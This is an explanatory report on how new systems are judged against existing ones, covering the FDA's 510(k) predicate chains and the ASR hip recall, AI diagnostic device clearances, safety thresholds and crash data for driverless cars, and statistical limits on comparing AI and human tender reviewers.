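The best-known failure of the 510(k) route is a hip replacement, the DePuy ASR XL, in which a metal ball moves against a metal cup. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical trial. UCSF reports that metal-on-metal hips often had repeat surgery rates at least four times those of traditional hips. They could also release chromium into the blood, with unknown effects. DePuy recalled the ASR worldwide in 2010.

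Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the implant's predicates, their predicates and so on, and found 95 devices in its ancestry. The chain ended with three metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. According to RAPS, these had gone out of use long before 2008 because they needed replacing much more often than other hips.

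Finding the ASR XL hip equivalent to its predicates gave the FDA very little information about its safety or effectiveness. Many predicates had never been assessed for either, so clearance meant only that the new hip was "no less safe and no less effective than a predicate". The ASR XL also took its features from several predicates, and no earlier device had combined them.

The comparison also used the wrong baseline. A patient who did not receive an ASR XL in 2008 would have received a conventional hip, not a McKee-Farrar. Australia's national joint registry, which records how long implants last, did compare the ASR with conventional hips, and the ASR's higher rate of repeat surgery was evident after nine months. A relative standard that used conventional hips as the baseline might have kept the device off the market.

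The law made it difficult for the FDA to refuse a poor predicate. A manufacturer could cite as a predicate a device that its maker had voluntarily recalled, unless the FDA or a court had formally ordered it off the market. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, said in 2012 that the agency had to accept such predicates. Congress had intended class III devices to move to premarket approval and told the FDA in 1990 to schedule the change, but the agency had not finished by the end of 2012.

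In 2011, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, found that 510(k) could not serve as a test of safety and effectiveness as long as it only required equivalence to earlier devices, most of which had never been assessed for either. The committee said it was not claiming that devices already on the market were unsafe. It recommended replacing 510(k), but the FDA kept it.

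Recall figures partly support that caution. Of 2,118 hip devices that the FDA cleared or approved between 1976 and 2020, manufacturers recalled 246, only 34 of them for reasons related to the implant's design. Recalls are a weak measure of safety, since a poor implant can stay on sale, but the figures suggest that the ASR was not typical.

In 2016, the FDA began requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips. In draft guidance in 2023, it advised manufacturers to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. These changes address unsafe predicates, but a new device can still be unsafe even if every predicate in its chain was safe.

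### How small losses add up

Testers set a non-inferiority margin, the most by which the new device may be worse than the existing one, because proving two devices exactly equal would take an unlimited number of patients. They accept the new device only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

The 2018 guidance describes a trial of this kind for a synthetic condom, with a latex condom as its predicate. The synthetic condom slipped slightly more often but met the non-inferiority requirement for slipping and breaking combined. The FDA would probably clear it, but with a label advising people to use it only if they are allergic to latex, because the extra risk is not worth taking for people who can use latex.

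Once cleared, the synthetic condom could serve as a predicate for another device, which might be slightly worse again. This is baseline drift, the slow loss of safety when each system is compared only with the one before it. If every generation fails more often than the last by the same proportion m, then:

failure rate after n generations = original rate × (1 + m)^n

Suppose the original device fails in 2% of patients and each new device has a failure rate 10% higher than its predecessor's. The rate rises to 2.2% after one generation and 3.22% after five, which is 61% higher than the original rate (1.1^5 = 1.61). After eight generations it has more than doubled.

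The 61% is a worst case. A device exactly at the margin passes a well-run trial only about 2.5% of the time. Suppose the trial is large enough to give a device equal to its predecessor a 90% chance of passing. A device that is worse by half the margin would then pass about 37% of the time, and five such devices in a row would have less than a 1% chance of all passing. Many new devices are also better than their predecessors, which brings the failure rate back down.

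The 510(k) route weakens this protection in two ways. Companies can try many designs, and only those that pass become predicates for later ones. More importantly, most submissions include no clinical trial, so a small loss of safety that appears only in patients could go unnoticed at every step. The ASR XL is poor evidence of such gradual losses, since its earliest predicates were already bad, but it shows how long a chain of predicates can grow without anyone checking the results in patients.

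The simplest remedy is to compare every generation with the same original device. With a 10% margin, the fifth generation could then be at most 10% worse than the first. But the original becomes outdated. If the best devices now fail half as often as the original, a new device that fails 10% more often than the original fails more than twice as often as the best ones. Comparing each new device with the best one in current use avoids this, but only if there are reliable records of how those devices perform.

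### How the FDA handles changing AI systems

This problem is more pressing for software because a company can release several versions in the time it takes to design one new hip implant. Most AI devices have reached the US market through 510(k), and the successors to IDx-DR show how the chain works.

The 2018 decision created a new device type, and its special controls require clinical data on sensitivity and specificity for every later device of that type. The FDA cleared EyeArt under this type in August 2020, with data from its own trial (Innolitics, *K200667*, 2020). In 2022 it cleared a third system, AEYE-DS. According to Innolitics' *K221183* (2022), the targets for AEYE-DS were a sensitivity above 82% and a specificity above 87%, and it achieved 93% and 91% in a trial of 531 people. IDx-DR's stated targets had been 85% and 82.5%.

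Although 510(k) is legally a relative standard, these later devices also needed their own evidence, and AEYE-DS had to meet fixed goals. That makes drift much less likely than it was for hip implants. But the special controls set no minimum score, so the goals can differ between devices.

Later versions of IDx-DR required less new evidence. For a version cleared in 2021, the manufacturer stated that the changes did not affect clinical performance and referred the FDA to the 2018 trial. The next version, IDx-DR 2.3, used the 2021 version as its predicate. Innolitics' *K213037* (2022) shows that the manufacturer tested it on data from the 2018 trial and found a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%, almost the same as the original results.

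Using the same patients each time keeps the comparison tied to the original device, which limits drift. But developers who know the test data can adjust a system to fit that data, even unintentionally. Testing on old photographs also can't show how a new version handles new cameras or a different mix of patients.

Some updates need no new submission. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it accepted a protocol defining how large a software change would require a new 510(k). Congress gave a legal basis to a broader version of this idea, the predetermined change control plan, in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. In the plan, a manufacturer describes its intended changes, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA agrees to the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

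To protect against drift, the law requires a company that wants to use such a device as a predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not a version changed later under the plan.

A change control plan can also produce false rejections. The guidance expects a manufacturer to abandon an update that misses any of the agreed criteria. An update that finds far more disease overall but does slightly worse in one group of patients might therefore go unreleased, leaving the older version in use. This is less serious than the same problem with a new device, since the manufacturer can submit the update to the FDA separately and argue that the overall gain outweighs the loss in that group.

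### Comparing AI with ordinary care

The IDx-DR trial measured accuracy against expert grades, but a system can be accurate without improving patients' health. Comparing AI with usual care is more informative, though what counts as usual care varies widely.

In a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, outperformed general physicians on simulated cases in which both had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that on very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Because the cases were simulated, the study could not measure whether real patients would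 have recovered sooner or suffered less harm. For very difficult cases, generalists working alone are also a weaker baseline than generalists in a hospital who can consult specialists.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in real breast cancer screening. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which an AI system first rated the risk. One radiologist then read most of the low-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which appear between screenings and include tumours that screening missed.

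The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This was 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The non-inferiority margin was 20%, so the AI-supported method passed, although the trial did not prove that it was better. An earlier analysis had found that the method reduced readings by 44%. The margin meant accepting the possibility of slightly more missed cancers in return for that saving. If five successive versions of the software each raised the interval cancer rate by the full 20% over the previous version, the final rate would be about two and a half times the original.

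## How much safer than a human driver must a driverless car be?

A medical trial such as MASAI can compare a new method with current practice before most patients depend on it. Driverless cars are harder to assess in advance because fatal crashes are so rare per mile that a fleet may have to run for years before anyone can tell whether it kills fewer people than human drivers do. Meanwhile, humans keep driving, and no rule requires them, as a group, to show that they are safe enough to continue. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016.

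### What waiting would cost

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), from the American research organisation RAND, describes a model for estimating how many lives would be lost because of a strict rule. The model projects US road deaths over several decades. Its inputs include how safe driverless cars are when they go on sale, how fast they improve, how quickly people switch to them and how much safer ordinary cars become. Kalra and Groves ran the model on 500 scenarios to compare three policies, which allowed sales once the cars were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver.

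RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios.

| | Release when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths. According to the study's wider findings, quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly all conditions in the short term and in all conditions in the long term, though some of the long-term totals were close.

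Very little of this saving comes from the first 10% improvement in safety. At 37,000 deaths a year, cars that are 10% safer and drive 5% of all miles would save 185 lives a year. If they drove 80% of all miles without becoming any safer, they would save about 3,000. If they were 90% safer and drove that same share, they would save about 26,600. The result therefore depends most on the assumption that cars improve faster once the public is using them. Kalra and Groves assume this because the software learns from varied roads, traffic and weather, and small test fleets gather that experience slowly.

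If developers could make the cars nearly perfect without selling them widely, waiting would do much less harm. Kalra and Groves considered this case and found it implausible, but it looks less so now. By June 2026, Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, less than a ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in a year. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on comparable streets. Because Waymo learned partly by carrying passengers on public roads, its record still supports letting a small fleet operate early, more strongly than it supports selling millions of cars that are only 10% safer than human drivers.

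The model also assumes that the public keeps accepting the cars after people die in them. Kalra conceded that a backlash against even a fairly safe car could halt the industry and cost more lives than any delay. She thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites a survey by Liu and colleagues suggesting that people might tolerate cars four or five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. Survey answers may differ from how people react to cars they have seen working for years.

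Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, though RAND says that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.

### How many miles would prove it

RAND didn't settle how anyone would know that a car was 10% safer than a human driver. Koopman and Widen put the American road death rate at about one per 74 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, a fleet would have to drive about 222 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher.

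Few developers could count on a clean run of that length, and a car only slightly better than people would probably fail. The table gives the distance a fleet must drive to have an 80% chance of showing that it kills fewer people than human drivers do. The calculation assumes the human death rate is known exactly and allows a 2.5% chance of finding a fleet safer when it isn't.

| True reduction in deaths per mile | Miles needed |
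|---|---|
| 10% | About 56 billion |
| 50% | About 1.8 billion |
| 75% | About 650 million |
| 90% | About 410 million |

A regulator could not enforce RAND's 10% policy by counting deaths, because that would take 56 billion miles of driving, about 200 times what Waymo has driven. The policy would save the most lives in RAND's model, but it is also the hardest to check. If regulators required proof from death counts, they would in effect be applying one of the stricter policies, whatever threshold they had announced.

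Researchers can compare injury rates much sooner. On the streets where Waymo operates, human-driven vehicles are involved in about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet could demonstrate a 10% lower rate in roughly 200 million miles. But fewer injuries may not mean fewer deaths. Koopman and Widen warn that every car in a fleet runs the same software, so one faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it. A power cut that disabled the traffic lights could disrupt hundreds of cars at once. The mileage formulas assume that crashes happen independently, and are too optimistic if they don't.

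### One car, four criteria

Engineers have several ready-made criteria for deciding how much risk is acceptable. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists six that developers of driverless cars might use, among others. Four of these are enough to show how much the verdicts can differ, and most of them need an estimate of the car's total risk, for which *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) gives the usual method:

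risk = sum over all scenarios of (how often it arises × chance of a crash × harm per crash)

Suppose pedestrians step out from behind a van in front of a car 1,000 times per million miles. If the car hits one in 100,000 of them and a tenth of those it hits die, this scenario contributes one death per billion miles.

Positive risk balance requires a driverless car's risk to be lower than that of human driving. A German government ethics commission proposed it in 2017, and the German car industry adopted it as its main guide. The comparison can be with the average driver in the average car. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* instead defines it as a comparison with a human driving a state-of-the-art vehicle, which is harder to beat.

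GAMAB, the French "at least as good overall" rule, has the form:

risk of the new system ≤ risk of the existing system

For a driverless car, the existing system could be human drivers or a robotaxi that is already in service.

The main criterion in the UK is ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). It requires the maker to add every available safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) points out that this is difficult to apply to driverless cars because they behave differently from people, so records of human driving may be a poor guide to how much harm a measure would prevent.

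Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) is a safety criterion from railway engineering. It is based on the lowest death rate of any age group, that of children between about 5 and 15, which is assumed to be 2 in 10,000 a year. Under MEM, a new technical system may add at most a twentieth of that rate, or one death a year per 100,000 people exposed to it.

A hypothetical driverless car causes 10 deaths per billion miles, compared with 13.5 for human drivers (one per 74 million miles) and 4 for a rival robotaxi already in service. The maker has left out a $1,000 sensor that would reduce the car's rate to 8. Over a life of 200,000 miles, the sensor would prevent 0.0004 deaths per car, worth $4,000 if the regulator values preventing a death at $10 million. A regular user travels 10,000 miles a year and, for simplicity, everyone killed is a user.

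| Criterion | Requirement | This car | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Under 13.5 deaths per billion miles | 10 | Accept |
| GAMAB, against the rival | At most 4 deaths per billion miles | 10 | Reject |
| ALARP | Every measure worth its cost | Sensor missing | Reject until fitted |
| MEM | At most 1 death a year per 100,000 users | 10 | Reject |

The ALARP rejection does the least harm, since the maker can add the sensor and reapply. The harm from a GAMAB rejection depends on how people would travel instead. In a city where the rival operates, they might ride in its cars. Elsewhere they would keep driving themselves, and rejecting the car would lead to 3.5 more deaths per billion miles.

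MEM produces the worst result. Human driving causes 13.5 deaths a year per 100,000 users, more than thirteen times the limit, so even a car ten times safer than human drivers would fail. The criterion is badly suited to judging a replacement for a dangerous system because it includes the deaths a new system causes but not those it prevents.

*What is an acceptable risk?* (2025), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, argues the opposite, that all four criteria allow too much risk. According to the paper, field data show that mature safety-critical systems in cars cause fewer incidents than a typical target would permit. A common target is one death per billion hours of use. At that rate, if 100,000 cars each use a driver-assistance system for 1,000 hours, there is about a 10% chance of at least one death. With a million cars and 5,000 hours each, the expected number of deaths is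 five.

Fraunhofer proposes a criterion called "effectively no fleet incidents", under which critical failures should be so unlikely that the maker expects none across the whole fleet during the product's life. The criterion counts breaches of safety goals instead of deaths, and less dangerous breaches count for less. In the simplest version, a breach's weight falls tenfold with each step down the car industry's hazard scale.

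This requirement makes sense for a driver-assistance feature, where a person is driving anyway and a fatal malfunction causes a death that would not otherwise have occurred. For a car that replaces the driver, it would be a severe pass-all-tests rule. At an average of 30 miles an hour, human drivers cause a death about every 2.5 million hours. To expect no more than one death in the larger fleet, the maker would need a car about 2,000 times safer than a human driver. The requirement also becomes stricter as the fleet grows, although a larger fleet of safer cars would save more people.

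### Why beating the average may not be enough

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, regard positive risk balance as necessary but insufficient. Their first concern is that companies will claim it too easily. Statistics on human drivers include snow, bad rural roads and drunk drivers, and the average American car is about 12 years old. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. A new robotaxi on dry city streets could therefore look several times safer than human drivers without driving any better.

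They give the example of a fleet with 10% fewer deaths than average, only because its cars brake automatically in an emergency and most older cars do not. The computer might be driving those cars less safely than a person would, with the benefit of the brakes masking the difference. The fair comparison is with a person driving the same car. They cite Noah Goodall's analysis of a partial automation feature, which estimated that the crash rate was 11% higher with the feature on than with it off.

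To a fair version of positive risk balance, Koopman and Widen add five further requirements:

- no shift of risk onto vulnerable groups, such as pedestrians, children or road workers;
- almost no careless driving, together with competent defensive driving;
- compliance with the industry's own safety standards;
- no unreasonable risk from any particular behaviour of the car;
- attention to ethics and fairness, including openness about crashes and no blaming of test drivers for the company's failings.

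A lower overall death toll can hide added risk to some people. Goodall imagined a car that would kill 1,000 fewer occupants and 100 more pedestrians. It would save 900 lives overall, but the pedestrians never chose to ride in it and would get nothing in return for the extra danger.

The requirement about careless driving follows from how courts decide fault. They judge each case on its facts, and having saved 1,000 lives doesn't excuse a driver who carelessly kills someone. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90% but causes all the remaining deaths by rolling through stop signs. They doubt that the public would accept it. They also want companies to count every crash, including those that are legally another driver's fault. A robotaxi that brakes for no visible reason might be hit from behind twice as often as a human driver without ever being legally at fault.

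Requiring all six at once is a pass-all-tests rule. Strictly enforced, the ban on shifting risk would reject Goodall's car and lose 900 lives to protect 100. Koopman and Widen accept that avoiding such shifts may limit how much good the technology does. Some people will find that loss acceptable, since an activity that endangers bystanders for its users' benefit is different from one that endangers only its users. But even if losing 900 lives is acceptable, someone still has to decide whether losing 9,000 would be.

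Chance can also cause a safer car to be rejected, but this problem is easier to avoid. Suppose a car makes its occupants much safer and leaves the risk to pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and road workers unchanged. Each of those four groups still has about an even chance of appearing slightly worse off in the data. A rule that rejects the car if any group's figure has risen would therefore reject it about 94% of the time. A rule that required statistically significant evidence of harm, with a 2.5% error rate for each group, would reject it about 10% of the time, but would also miss some real increases in risk, especially for small groups.

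Careless driving is usually easier to deal with because the maker can often correct it in software. When US regulators found Teslas rolling through stop signs, the company had to recall them, but a software update can complete such a recall without taking the cars away for long. Enforcing the requirement this way leads to a repair instead of a ban, and the delay does little harm. If regulators apply the same requirement before release, with no limit on how long the repair might take, they could keep a safer car off the road for years.

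### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo has to make this decision each time it changes its software, vehicles or service area. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, lists the twelve criteria the company uses.

Two of the criteria compare the car with human drivers. In one, Waymo simulates conflicts that other road users start and checks whether the car avoids them as well as a reference driver would. Waymo's internal reference is a model of a sober, attentive driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver. In the other, Waymo predicts the car's collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compares those rates with a human benchmark.

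Four more assess whether the car blocks traffic, obeys road rules, behaves safely around pedestrians and cyclists, and copes with situations likely to cause serious injury. The remaining six cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, requirements verification, software bugs, managing known risks and on-road monitoring. Several of these measure whether staff have finished the work properly rather than how the car drives.

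The people responsible for each method write a report on the release. A committee of senior managers turns the reports into a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can also approve a release with conditions. It can exclude dense fog, start with part of the fleet, cap the total mileage or allow more miles in a city where the software has driven extensively.

A mileage cap limits the harm from a false acceptance. If a release turned out to have twice the human rate of injury crashes, it would have about four more injury crashes than human drivers would before reaching a cap of one million miles. So the board can accept a release it is fairly sure is safe enough and gather the remaining evidence on the road, whereas a plain pass-or-fail rule would force it to reject the release.

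Favarò and colleagues say that one failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, and that no criterion formally outranks the others. Scores in the simulated conflicts are also combined by group, so a car can do worse than the reference driver in one scenario and still pass. But a single event has in the past been enough to block a whole release or restrict a service already running.

Outsiders cannot tell how strict all this is, because Waymo has not published the targets. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use. Until then, the company that profits from a release also sets the standard for it and uses its own judgement to weigh the results. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a system is ready. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found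 that developers still had trouble defining "safe enough". No participant reported a solution that generally worked.

### What Waymo's crash record shows

Crash data give a partial check on those private decisions. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers over the 271.3 million miles they had driven without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its published rates and percentages imply roughly these counts:

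| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The human figures come from police reports and traffic data for the same areas. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, as Koopman and Widen recommend. With only three serious crashes, chance could have affected the 95% reduction. If the human figure is treated as exact, the estimated range for the true reduction is still about 85% to 99%.

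The cars do not appear to have shifted risk onto people outside them. Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. The smallest improvement was in front-to-rear collisions, the type that Koopman and Widen worried about. Waymo had 88 front-to-rear collisions with injuries, against 169 expected, and they make up nearly half of its injury crashes.

The human baseline includes all local drivers, even drunk ones and those in old cars. Better equipment explains little of the difference in safety between driverless cars and this baseline. In an insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo covering 25 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had an injury claim rate 92% lower than that of all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than that of recent human-driven models. The same comparison can't be made with sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles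 they drive.

Other limits are harder to correct for. The data cover surface streets in cities with almost no snow, and the benchmark does not adjust for the time of day. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths, because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful one. It also combines the results of all its software releases. A new release with twice the usual rate of injury crashes would add only about seven in its first 10 million miles, which would hardly change a total of 183. The record is therefore better evidence about Waymo's past releases as a group than about the one now on the road, and it does not cover other companies' cars.

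Waymo compiles the figures itself, but from crash reports that US regulators require, and it publishes the data for others to check. Even allowing for all the limits above, the injury figures are far above RAND's 10% threshold and also exceed its 75% one. A rule requiring these cars to show fewer deaths before being allowed on the streets would still be keeping them off.

### What the rules now require

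In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and its maker must show that it poses no unreasonable risk. The January draft, quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), set the standard at a "competent and careful" driver.

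The careful driver in the UN standard is safer than the average driver in RAND's study, and the choice between them can decide whether a car is approved. Suppose that drunk and reckless drivers account for 5% of miles and 35% of deaths. Everyone else's death rate is then about 32% below average. A car 10% safer than average would be roughly 30% more dangerous than those careful drivers, so the UN standard would reject it. Rejection is right if the car would replace sober taxi drivers, but it would lead to more deaths if the car would mostly carry people home from bars who would otherwise have driven themselves.

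The rules set no number. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers must explain how they apply it, and no single approach is presumed to be better. A report on GlobalAutoRegs about the March meeting says the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Regulators are therefore less likely to reject a good car over one narrow failure, but two regulators could reach different verdicts on the same evidence.

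The rules come in two versions, and neither yet applies everywhere. One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The United Nations (2026) sent it to governments on 30 July, and unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The other is a global technical regulation, which each country has to put into its own law (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The European Union already requires manufacturers seeking approval for fully automated vehicles to document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users.

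The United States does not require federal approval before a vehicle is released. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, can order a recall if it later finds an unreasonable risk. According to Koopman and Widen, recalls normally concern one dangerous feature, and banning a whole vehicle because of its overall crash rate would be a dramatic departure from that practice. In its *Notice and Request for Comment*, NHTSA asked the public how the UN rules might relate to future American ones.

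Even without an approval stage, the federal standards can keep a driverless car off the road for reasons unrelated to crashes. Koopman and Widen note that many of the test procedures call for a steering wheel and a driver's seat. Regulators had rewritten the crash-protection tests by 2022, but in early 2024 a car without those parts could still need an exemption from other tests. The UN forum dealt with the same problem in June 2026 by amending about 90 of its regulations to cover vehicles with no controls for a human driver as well.

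## How can an AI system be compared with the process it would replace when the right answers are unknown?

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because there are records of crashes for both. Many office decisions leave no comparable record of errors. When companies bid for a government contract, the file contains every reviewer's scores, but nobody knows which scores were correct. If the government insists on proof that an AI reviewer is 95% accurate, it will reject every AI system because nobody can calculate the figure, and it will keep human reviewers whose accuracy is just as unknown.

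Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, a framework from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, give four reasons why the correct answers may be missing:

- Nobody can ever know them. A court that keeps a defendant in jail can't find out what he would have done on bail.
- They arrive late. A supplier's fraud may come to light years after it won the contract.
- They cost too much. Three experts could each spend five hours on a document and reach a reliable verdict, but not for every document.
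- The organisation doesn't collect them. It may prefer not to know how accurate or fair its reviewers are.

Checking is impossible only when the right answers cannot be known. Otherwise, an organisation can wait for answers that arrive late, pay for expensive ones in a sample of cases, and start collecting those it has neglected to collect.

### Three kinds of comparison

To estimate marginal risk, Chen and colleagues use substitutes that a computer can calculate from the two systems' outputs, because they can't measure either system's risk directly.

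| Comparison | What evaluators measure | What counts as better |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | How much the results change when the system judges the same document again, or a reworded copy | Less change |
| Capability | Benchmark scores, agreement with human reviewers, speed and cost | Higher scores, closer agreement, less time and money |
| Interaction dominance | Results of structured contests between the systems | More wins |

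A reviewer who gives the same bid a 4 on Monday and a 2 on Friday must be wrong at least once, so poor predictability is good evidence of error even when the right score is unknown. High predictability is much weaker evidence of accuracy, since a program that gave every bid a 3 would be perfectly predictable.

Capability is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues assume that a more capable system can also do more harm if nobody controls it, so a high benchmark score can count for or against a system. Measuring agreement with human reviewers penalizes a system for correcting their mistakes.

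A system shows interaction dominance by winning games with simple rules. In a persuasion duel, each system tries to change the other's view and loses points for changing its own without good reason. Other games reward a system for predicting its opponent's next move, or for summarising a text well enough for the opponent to reconstruct it. A panel of officials can't play the thousands of matches that two AI systems can, and skill at persuasion has little to do with scoring bids fairly.

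To combine the results, Chen and colleagues let evaluators declare one system better only if it is no worse on any chosen dimension and better on at least one. Otherwise, the evaluators call the systems incomparable and state what further tests might show which is better. This is a relative version of the pass-all-tests rule, so each added measure makes a good candidate less likely to pass. An organisation that treats "incomparable" as "not yet" would keep the incumbent.

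Their own case study would probably have ended that way. It covered predictability and capability for an AI system that reviews applications, and gave no figures for its findings. Human and AI reviewers both gave stable scores, but the AI was slightly more sensitive to rewording. The AI agreed with people less than people generally agreed with each other, and its scores may have favoured large suppliers. But it saved time, so it was better in some respects and worse in others.

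### The tender trial

Lee and colleagues, most of them also at CSIRO, applied the same approach to a government pilot. Normally, two people score each bid independently and settle differences by discussion or with a third person's help. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of the two. The developers gave it the bid and the scoring criteria but didn't train it on past decisions, because it might then have agreed with the human reviewers by imitating them.

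The trial used 200 synthetic tender cases, prepared from historical scoring rubrics. Human-human pairs and AI-human pairs judged the same cases under the same protocol. Inconsistency averaged 3.0% for the human-human pairs and 2.8% for the AI-human pairs.

Lee and colleagues then turned the result into a safety case.

| Part of the safety case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The AI-based process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the human-only process |
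| Comparative argument | AI-human pairs were no less consistent than human pairs |
| Threshold argument | The inconsistency that the AI adds is below a limit of 5%, set in advance |
| Evidence | The test cases, a statistical report, summaries of expert reviews, and the protocol and scripts |

They saw no need to argue separately that pairs of human reviewers are a suitable baseline, since procurement policy already accepts such pairs. They concluded that the government could safely adopt the AI alongside human reviewers or as a partial replacement.

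Lee and colleagues first define the 5% limit as the maximum difference between the inconsistency rates of AI-human and human-human pairs, but later compare it with the AI-human rate itself, which was 2.8%. The first use would allow the AI-human rate to reach 8%, more than two and a half times the human-human rate. The second would still allow a rate two-thirds higher than the human-human rate.

The claim is also much broader than the main result. Consistency is only one part of reliability, and two reviewers can be consistently unfair. Suppose that, on a five-point scale, the AI scores large suppliers 0.4 points higher than the person it replaced would have. Averaging the two reviewers' scores gives those suppliers an extra 0.2 points, enough to win a close contest. If a third reviewer steps in only when scores differ by a full point, as in Chen and colleagues' example, a shift of 0.4 points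 would rarely trigger a check.

### Is a difference of 0.2 points real?

The 0.2-point difference is far too small to show that the AI-human pairs were more consistent. If the percentages are shares of the 200 cases, it amounts to less than half a case. Assuming the two sets of judgements are independent, the 95% confidence interval ranges from the AI-human pairs being about 3.5 points better than the human pairs to 3.1 points worse.

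By the formula given earlier for comparing two failure rates, reliably telling 3.0% from 2.8% would take about 110,000 cases for each kind of pair. Using the same cases for both would reduce the number, but not below about 4,000. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) calculated in advance that it needed 1,500 samples for a 90% chance of detecting an effect based on the gap between 87.7% and 89.3% accuracy. That gap is eight times as large as the one between 3.0% and 2.8%.

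The trial better supports the weaker claim that the AI-human pairs were not much worse. Even a difference of 3.1 points would be within a 5-point limit. But it would mean that inconsistency had roughly doubled, so the government would have to decide whether it could accept that.

### When reviewers agree on a wrong answer

The main problem with measuring agreement is that it doesn't show which answers are right, and a larger trial would not solve this. In its statistical guidance on diagnostic tests, the FDA warns that two tests "could agree and both be wrong". It adds that a new test isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with an old one.

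In the invented example below, a human reviewer makes the wrong accept-or-reject decision on 10% of bids. The second reviewer is another person, an accurate AI, or an AI that repeats half of the first reviewer's mistakes. The other person and the accurate AI make their mistakes independently of the first reviewer.

| Second reviewer | Own error rate | Pair disagrees | Both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
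| Another person | 10% | 18% | 1% |
| Accurate AI | 2% | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| AI with shared errors | 10% | 10% | 5% |

The AI with shared errors produces the most consistent pair of reviewers but the worst decisions. Somebody looks at a bid again only when the two reviewers disagree, so a bad decision goes through when both are wrong. With this AI, that would happen 500 times in 10,000, compared with 100 for two people and 20 for the accurate AI.

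How often an AI repeats human mistakes depends on the task, and the tender trial did not measure it. There is more evidence about AI systems repeating each other's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often choose the same wrong answer, especially when both are accurate overall. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. These findings make agreement between independent systems a weak sign of reliability, though Chen and colleagues count it as one. They are also a reason not to replace both human reviewers with AI and rely on disagreements between the systems to reveal mistakes.

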